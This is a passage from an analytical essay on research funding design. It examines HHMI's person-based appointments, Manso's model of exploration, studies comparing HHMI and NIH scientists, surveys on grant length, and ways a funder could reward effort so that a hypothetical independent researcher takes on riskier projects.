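When HHMI announced new investigators in 2021, its president, Erin O'Shea, described its principle as "people, not projects" (Harvard Gazette, *Seven Harvard affiliates named Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators*, 2021). Candidates submit a résumé and a research summary of about 3,000 words, while sample R01 applications are more than five times as long. A scientist funded this way can abandon a failing idea without breaking a promise to the funder, but the funder has to predict what the scientist will do with several years of freedom.

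Most funders judge both the person and the project. NIH panels score the investigator as well as the plan, and HHMI considers what candidates intend to study. Ricón guesses that the NIH's decisions depend 80 per cent on the project and HHMI's 70 per cent on the person. HHMI's money does not cover every cost, so some of its investigators, including the gene-editing researcher Feng Zhang, also win NIH grants for specific projects.

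Judging people well takes time. Warren Weaver, who ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences programme for more than 20 years, told its officers to visit candidates' laboratories and talk to them there. He distrusted written references because referees tend to hide a candidate's faults. He wanted officers to spend years getting to know shrewd scientists who would speak frankly about younger ones. He also advised officers to fund only candidates of unquestioned excellence: "If you need to hesitate at all, the answer is surely no."

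That rule would exclude Ruth and most other newcomers. Ricón argues that a personal approach is either expensive or elitist, because a funder can get to know only a limited number of people.

### Manso's theory of exploration

In *Motivating Innovation* (2011), the economist Gustavo Manso explains why job security might change what people work on. He models someone who works for two periods and can either repeat a known method or explore a new one. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but a success would show that it is better than the known one. Exploring therefore lowers the chance of success in the first period but may raise it in the second.

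In an illustrative example, a known method succeeds half the time. A new method is equally likely to be worthless or to succeed 80 per cent of the time, so its chance of success on the first attempt is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If the first attempt succeeds, the researcher knows the new method is not worthless and uses it again. If it fails, the researcher returns to the known method.

| Expected successes | Known method | New method |
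|---|---|---|
| First period | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Second period, following a success | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 |
| Second period, following a failure | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |
| **Total with funding guaranteed** | **1.00** | **1.02** |
| **Total if renewal requires a first success** | **0.75** | **0.72** |

With guaranteed funding, exploring is slightly better than using the known method. If renewal requires a success in the first period, a researcher who fails loses whatever they would have achieved afterwards. Researchers who explore fail more often, so they lose more (0.30 compared with 0.25), and the known method becomes the better choice.

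The renewal rule makes only a small difference. With guaranteed funding, the new method is worth trying if it has at least a 48 per cent chance of being good. The rule raises this threshold to 52 per cent, so it changes the decision only for methods between the two. The result also depends on stopping after two periods. With a third period under the same rule, trying the new method would be ahead again, with 0.98 expected successes against 0.88, because a better method also helps the researcher win later renewals. But it would still carry a 60 per cent chance of losing funding after the first period, compared with 50 per cent for the known method. A researcher who can't take that risk may choose the known method anyway.

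A funder can encourage exploration without guaranteeing the whole second period. In this example, exploring is the better choice if a researcher who fails can expect more than 60 per cent of another term's funding. A two-year phase-out after a five-year term provides only 40 per cent. But if HHMI also renewed half of the researchers who failed, half would get a full term and half would get 40 per cent of one, for an average of 70 per cent. The lenient first review may therefore matter as much as the phase-out.

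Manso also considers how an employer should pay people when it can't see which method they use. Paying for an early success would encourage the known method, which is more likely to produce one. The best contract for encouraging exploration pays for two successes in a row and for a success that follows a failure, so someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails.

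If the new method is very likely to fail at first, the best contract may reward early failure, because failure is then a good sign that the person tried it. In the example above, however, a first failure is 1.2 times as likely with the new method as with the known one (0.60 compared with 0.50), while two successes are 1.28 times as likely (0.32 compared with 0.25). Two successes are therefore the better sign of exploration, and the employer should reward those.

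Successive short contracts can motivate routine work just as well as one long contract. But they make it more expensive, and sometimes impossible, to encourage exploration. If the employer has to pay everything owed after the first period, rewarding success encourages people to use the known method, and rewarding failure encourages them to do nothing. The threat of dismissal discourages idleness but can also discourage exploration. Manso finds that feedback is essential because people need to know whether the new method has failed before they choose what to do next.

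A funder of individual researchers can often see more than the employer in Manso's model can. Manso notes that an employer with even imperfect information about someone's choice of method should base pay on that information as well as on results. An evaluator who reads Ruth's notes could therefore credit her for testing a promising idea properly, even if it failed.

People may also doubt that a funder will tolerate failure. Manso describes how Bank of America used 25 branches to test new services and told the team in charge to expect 30 per cent of its experiments to fail. Only 10 per cent failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that they were trying to win the bank's acceptance and feared they would lose it if too many experiments failed.

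In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso tested the theory in a laboratory experiment. Participants explored more when the payment scheme tolerated early failure and rewarded later success. This is good evidence that the mechanism can work, although the experiment involved a short task rather than a career.

### Taking the risk anyway

Some scientists pursue risky ideas without the protection of a long appointment. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2012) describe in *NIH Peer Review* how Mario Capecchi asked the NIH in 1980 to fund three projects. Reviewers liked the first two, which built on his earlier work, but thought the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The NIH funded the grant and advised him to drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into it instead, knowing that failure would end his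 funding. The project worked within four years, the NIH renewed the grant, and Capecchi shared a Nobel prize for the technique in 2007.

His case shows that a renewable project grant can lead to a breakthrough, but scientists who took similar gambles and lost are much less likely to be written about. Established scientists also have a safer way to explore, because they can use one grant to do the work they will propose in the next. Applicants have often completed two of a proposal's three aims before they apply. Newcomers have no earlier grant to pay for this work.

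Ricón also discusses a different model, by Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2015), in which a funder gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and ending those that do not soon show promise. He replies that this takes the available projects as given. Researchers who expect an early review may never propose slow projects. The argument for long appointments therefore depends on whether researchers change their plans in response to how they are funded.

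### The comparison with NIH scientists

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared HHMI investigators with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. The study followed 73 investigators, appointed between 1993 and 1995, until 2006. The main comparison group was 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers.

The HHMI group had stronger records from the start, so the researchers adjusted the comparison in two ways. First, they estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from their career age, gender, degree, type of laboratory, NIH funding and highly cited papers as last author (usually the head of the laboratory). They chose the last two measures because HHMI administrators said they looked for people who were independent of their mentors and could run a laboratory. The researchers then gave more weight to prize winners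 who resembled HHMI appointees. Second, they compared how much each group's output changed after the appointment, so that a constant difference in ability would not affect the result.

Their preferred estimates suggest that an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's number of papers by 39 per cent and the number among the most cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. Another estimate, which they considered less vulnerable to trends that began before the appointment, put the increase in top papers at 43 per cent.

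HHMI investigators also had more failures. They published 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than their least cited paper from before their appointment, after adjusting for each paper's age. The researchers thought this was hard to explain if HHMI had simply chosen better scientists. But the investigators published 39 per cent more papers altogether, so failures hardly changed as a share of their output. A scientist who did the same kind of work with a larger team could have had a similar increase. The rise in top papers is harder to explain by volume alone, because it was much larger than the rise in total output.

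The evidence on topics is more direct. The keywords describing the subjects of HHMI investigators' papers changed more after their appointment than those of the comparison group. MIT News reported, based on an earlier version of the study, that the keywords investigators introduced into their work were about 10 per cent more varied. A wider range of journals also cited their papers.

This suggests that the investigators moved into subjects that were new to them, but it is less clear that those subjects were new to science. The researchers also measured how recently each keyword had entered the literature. Ricón points out that the difference was not statistically significant in the more robust estimate, and puts it at about 0.027 years, or ten days, in the other estimates. Scientists can change topics without choosing riskier ones, so the keyword results are better evidence that the investigators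 were free to change subjects than that they were willing to risk failure.

### Rising scientists

HHMI may have chosen scientists who were about to do exceptional work anyway. It interviews candidates, and its reviewers can notice qualities that publication records don't show. The researchers' statistical model explained only 16 per cent of the variation in who won an appointment, so many factors outside the model could have affected selection.

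Ricón compares the problem to choosing among fund managers with equally good results, some of whom are skilled and others lucky. Suppose every scientist in the HHMI group and the comparison group published four top papers in the five years before the appointment. HHMI's interviewers picked only people who would keep up this rate, but half of the comparison group had been lucky and would normally publish two. Over the next five years, the HHMI group would average four papers and the comparison group three. HHMI would seem to have raised output by a third even though it had no effect.

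Luck alone could produce the 43 per cent estimate only if the comparison group's output fell by 30 per cent, and the 96 per cent estimate only if it fell by almost half. Ricón notes that the comparison group published fewer top papers after the appointment date, a decline the study doesn't explain. Selection could therefore account for much of the smaller estimate, but it could account for the larger one only if the researchers matched the groups very badly.

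The unadjusted figures also suggest a smaller effect. Before their appointment, HHMI investigators had published, on average, 2.28 times as many top papers as the prize winners. By the end of the data, they had published 2.65 times as many, counting papers from before the appointment. If the prize winners published as many top papers after the appointment date as before it, the ratio for later papers alone would be about 3.0, roughly a third higher than before the appointment.

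Azoulay and his co-authors gave three reasons to doubt that HHMI had merely found scientists who were ready to explore. The HHMI investigators' earlier work was similar to the prize winners' in novelty and in the range of journals that cited it. Similar panels, sometimes with the same members, had chosen both groups. HHMI candidates needed their universities to nominate them, so adventurous scientists could not put themselves forward. Ricón replies that universities knew what HHMI liked and could nominate adventurous people. Scientists now apply directly, so a repeat of the study with recent appointees would be more vulnerable to the objection that adventurous scientists had selected themselves.

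Ricón finds the 96 per cent estimate suspiciously large. He is also worried that he could find no serious attempt to challenge the study, even though more than 400 works had cited it. He concludes that the data are compatible with the estimate but too weak to establish it. The 43 per cent figure is a better guide to the possible effect of an appointment, but may still be too high.

### Money and prestige

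An HHMI appointment also brings more money than an R01. Ricón puts HHMI's support at around $1 million a year, while the average R01 in 2012 was $1.7 million over three to five years, or about $340,000 to $570,000 a year. The difference in total budgets was smaller, because many successful scientists hold several grants and HHMI money replaced some of the investigators' NIH funding. Before their appointment, the investigators had received 35 per cent more from the NIH than the prize winners, but by the end of the data they had received 18 per cent less.

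The study can't separate the effects of money, time and freedom, since every HHMI investigator received all three. The earlier version partly addressed this by also comparing the investigators with 92 scientists who held the NIH's longer MERIT awards. The investigators published about as many papers in the most cited 5 per cent as the MERIT holders, and 50 per cent more in the top 1 per cent. Compared with the prize winners, they published twice as many in the top 5 per cent and three times as many in the top 1 per cent. The gap with MERIT holders may be smaller because longer NIH support had similar benefits, or just because MERIT holders were better scientists than the prize winners.

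Like HHMI, the NIH's Pioneer Award funds people rather than detailed projects. It provides about $700,000 a year but lasts only five years. For an evaluation of the award, 94 experts rated highly cited papers by 35 winners from 2004 to 2006 and by several other groups. They rated the winners' papers well above those by similar R01 holders and slightly below those by HHMI investigators. The small gap between Pioneer winners and HHMI investigators may mean that the additional years of an HHMI appointment add little, although both programmes choose outstanding people, which may explain most of their success.

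Both programmes look less impressive relative to their cost. With the money spent on the Pioneer awards, the NIH could have funded enough randomly chosen R01s to produce about twice as many papers and more citations in total. A funder that mainly wants rare breakthroughs might still prefer the Pioneer awards, because their best papers attracted more citations than the best from randomly chosen grants.

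An earlier report on the Pioneer Award looked at applicants whom the NIH had turned down. About 80 per cent pursued at least part of their idea anyway, and 24 per cent pursued all of it, using other grants or working without funding. Established scientists with a laboratory can evidently do a good deal of ambitious work without a special award. This would be much harder for someone like Ruth, who has no other source of research money.

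Prestige could also improve results without changing how anyone chooses problems. An HHMI appointment may attract more attention to a scientist's papers and better students to the laboratory. HHMI investigators trained an average of 1.13 future winners of early-career prizes each, compared with 0.24 for the original prize winners. Azoulay and his co-authors thought that talented, adventurous trainees probably sought out HHMI laboratories. If so, some of the change in topics may have come from the trainees. Prestige may explain part of the rise in citations, but it explains the investigators' change of keywords less convincingly.

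To test whether the length of support itself matters, a funder would have to vary it while keeping the money and the selection of scientists the same. Surveys can do this with hypothetical grants, but nobody has done it with HHMI appointments.

### Beyond an elite

Azoulay told MIT News that the study was "the first word on the topic, not the last", and that it did not conclude that the NIH should become a version of HHMI. He said that science also needs incremental work to refine its breakthroughs, and that the right balance between the two was an open question. Different kinds of grants could support different kinds of research.

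HHMI supports fewer than 300 investigators, and they come from a small part of American science. Montanari found that Stanford had 22 and the University of California, Berkeley, had 21. In 2024, HHMI told its investigators that it planned to reserve its next competition for institutions with at most one investigator. The neuroscientist Cory Miller doubted that this would change much, because most investigators had trained in HHMI laboratories. Results for this group may not apply to typical scientists, who might use the same freedom less well.

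The cost would also be prohibitive. The NIH had about 27,000 active R01s in 2012. Giving each one what an HHMI investigator now receives would cost about $42 billion a year, more than the NIH's budget at the time of about $30 billion. A funder could offer longer terms without such large budgets, but the HHMI study provides no evidence on how well that would work.

Canada's health research agency tried funding people on a larger scale, spending about $100 million of its annual $600 million on seven-year Foundation Grants. It later ended the programme because of inequities between genders, subjects and institutions. Ricón found no analysis of whether the grants had led to better science.

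The phase-out may be the easiest part of HHMI's model to copy in grants to individual researchers. A two-year phase-out after a seven-year term is proportional to about three and a half months after a 12-month grant, or $17,000 for Ruth. That is more than the $12,000 she would get if funders followed each grant with one a fifth as large. In the two-period example, $17,000 alone would still not be enough to make exploring the better choice.

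## Surveys of researchers on longer and larger grants

A survey can vary the length of a hypothetical grant while keeping its size and terms the same, which the HHMI study could not do. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) did this with 4,175 American professors. Longer grants made tenured professors slightly more willing to take risks, but did not have this effect on professors without tenure.

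### Hypothetical grants of random length

The length of real grants is hard to study separately from their size, because few are both long and small. Myers and Tham looked at 222,041 grants that large American research universities received between 2000 and 2012. Fewer than 1.5 per cent ran for more than six years and were worth less than $1 million.

They therefore emailed 131,672 professors at about 150 universities, in subjects from history to medicine. Only 3.3 per cent completed the survey. Of the professors in the final sample, 59 per cent had tenure, a permanent post.

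Each professor imagined receiving an unexpected grant for any research they liked. The grant had a random amount between $100,000 and $2 million and a random length between 2 and 10 years. The professor then chose, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would allow. The table shows the effect of doubling the grant's length or amount, in percentage points, converted from Myers and Tham's estimates.

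| Change to research | Share choosing it | Effect of doubling length | Effect of doubling amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge ongoing projects | 61% | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Increase speed | 36% | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Pursue less related projects | 33% | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| Increase accuracy or reliability | 17% | +1.2 | −0.2 |

Of the five effects of grant length, only the effect on speed is statistically significant. Each professor had to choose exactly two changes, so when fewer chose speed, more had to choose something else. Those choices were spread fairly evenly over the other four options, so longer grants did not shift the average professor's choices towards risk in particular.

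Myers and Tham think the result for speed shows that scientists race partly to secure their next funding. This supports the worry that short grants favour quick results, but a professor who chose "increase speed" may have meant doing the same project faster, not switching to an easier one.

Larger grants led professors to expand what they were already doing. They also seemed to discourage new directions, although that effect is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. One possible reason is that a new direction needs scarce people, such as a postdoctoral researcher with the right skills, and money alone can't produce them quickly.

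### Tenure and willingness to take risks

Myers and Tham also looked for characteristics that predicted how professors would respond to a longer grant, and tenure was the best predictor. By one of their estimates, doubling a grant's length made tenured professors about 3 percentage points more likely to choose riskier projects, and those without tenure about 4 points less likely. The second figure is only weak evidence that long grants make people more cautious, because it comes from a search through many possible differences between professors.

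Longer grants have only a small effect, even on tenured professors. At the same rate, extending a grant from two years to ten would raise the share of them choosing riskier projects by about 7 percentage points. With an average grant, 59 per cent of tenured professors would choose such projects, compared with 47 per cent of those without tenure. This 12-point gap is larger than the effect of the longer grant, but job security may explain only part of it, because tenured professors are also older and better established.

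Funders rarely change their grants that much. In 2015 one NIH institute introduced awards about 30 per cent longer and 15 per cent smaller than an R01. Myers and Tham estimate that such a change would shift the share of professors choosing any of the five options by about 1 percentage point.

Myers told Nature (2024) that professors who need a new contract every year or two care more about performing well within that time than about whether a grant lasts five years or ten. Carl Bergstrom, a biologist who studies science funding, suggested that changing one grant may have too little effect on scientists' overall incentives.

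### How much money an extra year is worth

In a second experiment, an imaginary donor offered each professor a choice of two grants. The first lasted two to five years and had a stated amount. The second lasted six to ten years, and the professor named the amount that would make it equally attractive. On average, the first grant was worth $782,000 over 3.5 years, and professors would have accepted $607,000 over eight years instead.

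Myers and Tham summarised these answers with a formula for the value of a grant of amount *A* and duration *D*:

value = *A*^0.77 × *D*^0.23

According to the formula, a 1 per cent increase in money is worth more than three times as much as a 1 per cent increase in time. A professor with a typical grant would give up about $57,000, or 7 per cent of the money, for one more year. The figure falls to $34,000 without the tenth of respondents most willing to trade money for time.

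Professors who raised the least money per hour of fundraising would give up $72,000, compared with $47,000 for those who raised the most. Tenured professors would give up $56,000, only slightly less than the $59,000 for those still working towards tenure. Myers and Tham conclude that grant length probably affects who applies more than how the winners do their research.

All these answers concern hypothetical grants, and people may behave differently with real ones. The response rate was low, but Myers and Tham found no sign that this caused serious bias. They offered randomly chosen professors rewards or extra reminders, which more than doubled the response rate, and used this variation to check whether reluctant respondents answered differently.

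### From professors' grants to living costs

The formula doesn't make sense for a grant like Ruth's, which covers living costs. It implies that $48,600 over two years is as good as $60,000 over one. A professor might agree, because the university pays their salary and the grant pays for research, but Ruth would have to live on about $24,000 a year. A funder extending her grant would have to add money in proportion to the time, so she could hardly accept less money per year for a longer grant, as the professors considered doing.

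The professors already had an average of $431,000 in guaranteed research funding for the next five years. They earned an average of $157,000 a year, only $25,000 of it from grants. The shortest grant in the survey lasted two years, four times as long as a six-month stipend. Even the professors without tenure were much more secure than most independent researchers.

If longer grants encourage risk only in people whose careers can survive a failure, a few more months will not make Ruth bolder. But if Myers's explanation is right, they might. A professor with two years left on a contract faces the same deadline whether the grant lasts five years or ten. Ruth has no contract apart from her grant, so extending it from six months to twelve also doubles the length of her job.

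The second reading seems more plausible, because the grant provides nearly all of Ruth's incentives and only some of a professor's. Several alignment researchers have said that the end of a grant threatened their careers as well as their projects. But Ruth would still face a deadline after 12 months, whereas a tenured professor can fail and keep a salary. The survey can't show how long a stipend, or how much support after a failure, people without jobs would need before they chose harder problems.

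### The Fast Grants survey

A survey of Fast Grants recipients seems to show a much larger effect. Fast Grants was an emergency programme that began in April 2020 and made more than 260 grants for COVID-19 research, the first of them within 48 hours. Recipients had to run their own laboratory or research programme and already be working on the disease.

The founders of Fast Grants asked recipients how their research would change if they could spend their existing funding without constraints. *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (a16z, 2021) reports that 78 per cent said they would change their research programme "a lot". Of those who responded, 81 per cent said their research would become more ambitious, 62 per cent said they would work outside their usual field, and 44 per cent said they would pursue more hypotheses that others considered unlikely.

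The question was about freedom to spend grant money, which a scientist could have or lack on a grant of any length. Some respondents may have imagined longer funding as well, but the founders didn't ask a second group about having more time under the old rules, so the survey can't isolate the effect of grant length.

The sample was also unusual, because these scientists had moved quickly into urgent research, often while waiting for permission to redirect other grants. A funder that wanted to promote flexible funding ran the survey, and its founders did not publish the number of respondents. The answers are good evidence that many successful scientists felt constrained, but 78 per cent is a poor estimate of how many would really change the direction of their research.

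The results of the two surveys are compatible. Myers and Tham let every professor spend the imaginary grant on any research, so longer grants offered no more freedom than shorter ones. Myers and Tham also asked about one additional grant, while Fast Grants recipients considered all their existing funding. If Bergstrom is right that one grant changes little, the Fast Grants survey should show larger effects.

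Later programmes have also given researchers both freedom and long terms. Fortune (2023) reported that the Arc Institute, a biomedical research organisation that builds on lessons from Fast Grants, funds scientists for eight-year terms without tying the money to a project. Comparing its scientists with others would present the same difficulty as the HHMI study.

### Why rewarding results discourages risk

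Funders' demands for results may be reasonable even if scientists want freedom and longer grants don't reduce risk-taking. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) explains that someone who sees only that a project failed can't tell whether the researcher tried something difficult or did very little work.

In Gross and Bergstrom's model, the scientific community decides how to reward its members with jobs, money and prestige. Researchers choose how hard to work and how risky a project to attempt. They dislike both effort and uncertainty about their income. The community sees only what they publish. Manso's theory of exploration concerns a similar problem between an employer and a worker.

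In the main example, a researcher who works as hard as possible has a probability *r* of producing nothing publishable. A successful project is worth *r* on average, so riskier projects produce better results when they succeed. The expected value of a project is therefore *r*(1 − *r*), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when *r* is 0.5 and half of all projects fail.

If the community rewarded everyone equally, nobody would have a reason to work. It therefore has to reward a publication more than a failure, but this makes risky projects less attractive. It could offset this with very large rewards for major discoveries, but that would leave many hard-working people with little. The arrangement researchers like best is a compromise with less risk and less effort, and it produces 0.203, about a fifth below the maximum.

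If the community can see how hard researchers work, it can pay everyone who works hard the same amount, whatever happens to their project. Researchers then have no reason to avoid risk, even if nobody else can tell how risky their projects are.

In the model, all researchers are alike and each attempts one project, whereas real scientists can combine safe and risky work or rescue something useful from a failure. Gross and Bergstrom's proof that researchers take too little risk covers only cases where effort affects the chance of publishing but not the quality of what gets published, though a numerical example suggests the result holds more widely. In *Can scientific productivity be optimized?*, Curry questions the starting assumption that scientists who take greater risks are more likely to make important discoveries.

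Gross and Bergstrom also apply their argument to funders that ask for risky proposals but expect evidence of past productivity before they fund a researcher again. They think this sends a mixed message but may still be a sensible compromise. As in Manso's model, a funder that can see some of the work has less need for this compromise.

### The cost of a guarantee

Suppose Ruth is near the start of a 12-month grant and values a second year of funding at $60,000. Working hard this year would mean giving up free time she values at $15,000. A safe project has an 80 per cent chance of success and a risky one 30 per cent, but neither can succeed unless she works hard. The table shows the expected value of her second year, minus the value of any free time she gives up, under three renewal rules. Under the last rule, the funder renews everyone who succeeds, 90 per cent of people who work hard but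 fail, and, by mistake, 20 per cent of people who do nothing.

| Renewal rule | Does nothing | Safe project | Risky project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed | $60,000 | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| Only after a success | $0 | $33,000 | $3,000 |
| After a success or evidence of proper work | $12,000 | $43,800 | $40,800 |

If Ruth cared only about money and free time, she would do best not to work under a guarantee. If renewal depends on success, she would work but choose the safe project. Under the last rule, working is worthwhile, and she would give up only $3,000 by choosing the risky project. Her interest in the question could easily outweigh that.

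Most people who apply for such grants care about their subject, so a guarantee may still be better than requiring success. Suppose the funder values a safe success at $100,000 and a risky one at $500,000. Safe projects are worth $80,000 on average and risky ones $150,000. If everyone who works under a guarantee chooses a risky project, the guarantee produces more research in the first year unless at least 47 per cent of people do nothing. If a risky success is worth only $300,000, that threshold falls to 11 per cent. Under the guarantee, the funder also commits another $60,000 to each person who does nothing.

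### Progress reports, stages and notice

Progress reports are the simplest way to make effort visible. Fast Grants asked scientists for only a paragraph each month and let them redirect the money within COVID-19 research. In a report like this, Ruth could describe what she had tried, why it failed and what she would try next. The evaluator does not have to be very accurate, because in the example working is worthwhile for Ruth as long as it raises her chance of renewal by more than 25 percentage points.

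Reports can also bring back the pressure for quick results if evaluators only count achievements. No one seems to have tested whether reports that cover effort and failed attempts encourage or discourage risk-taking.

A funder can also commit money in stages. It could promise Ruth three years at $60,000 a year, check after each of the first two that she was working seriously, and give six months' notice if it decided to stop. If she did nothing, stopping after the first check would limit the funder's loss to $90,000 instead of $180,000. If she worked hard and failed, the check would not end her funding. The evaluator would also see a full year of work, because the notice period would cover her living costs while she looked for something else.

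Giving researchers paid notice costs less than guaranteeing their grants. If the funder stopped one in five grants at the first review, six months' pay for those researchers would average $6,000 per researcher funded. But staged commitments require the funder to set aside money for later years, which many small funds can't do.

These measures work best when an evaluator can recognise a serious attempt, which is easier with experiments, because they leave code and data behind, than with abstract theory. A newcomer whose theory is as hard to judge as Vanessa Kosoy's might work hard all year and still be unable to prove to a funder that they had.
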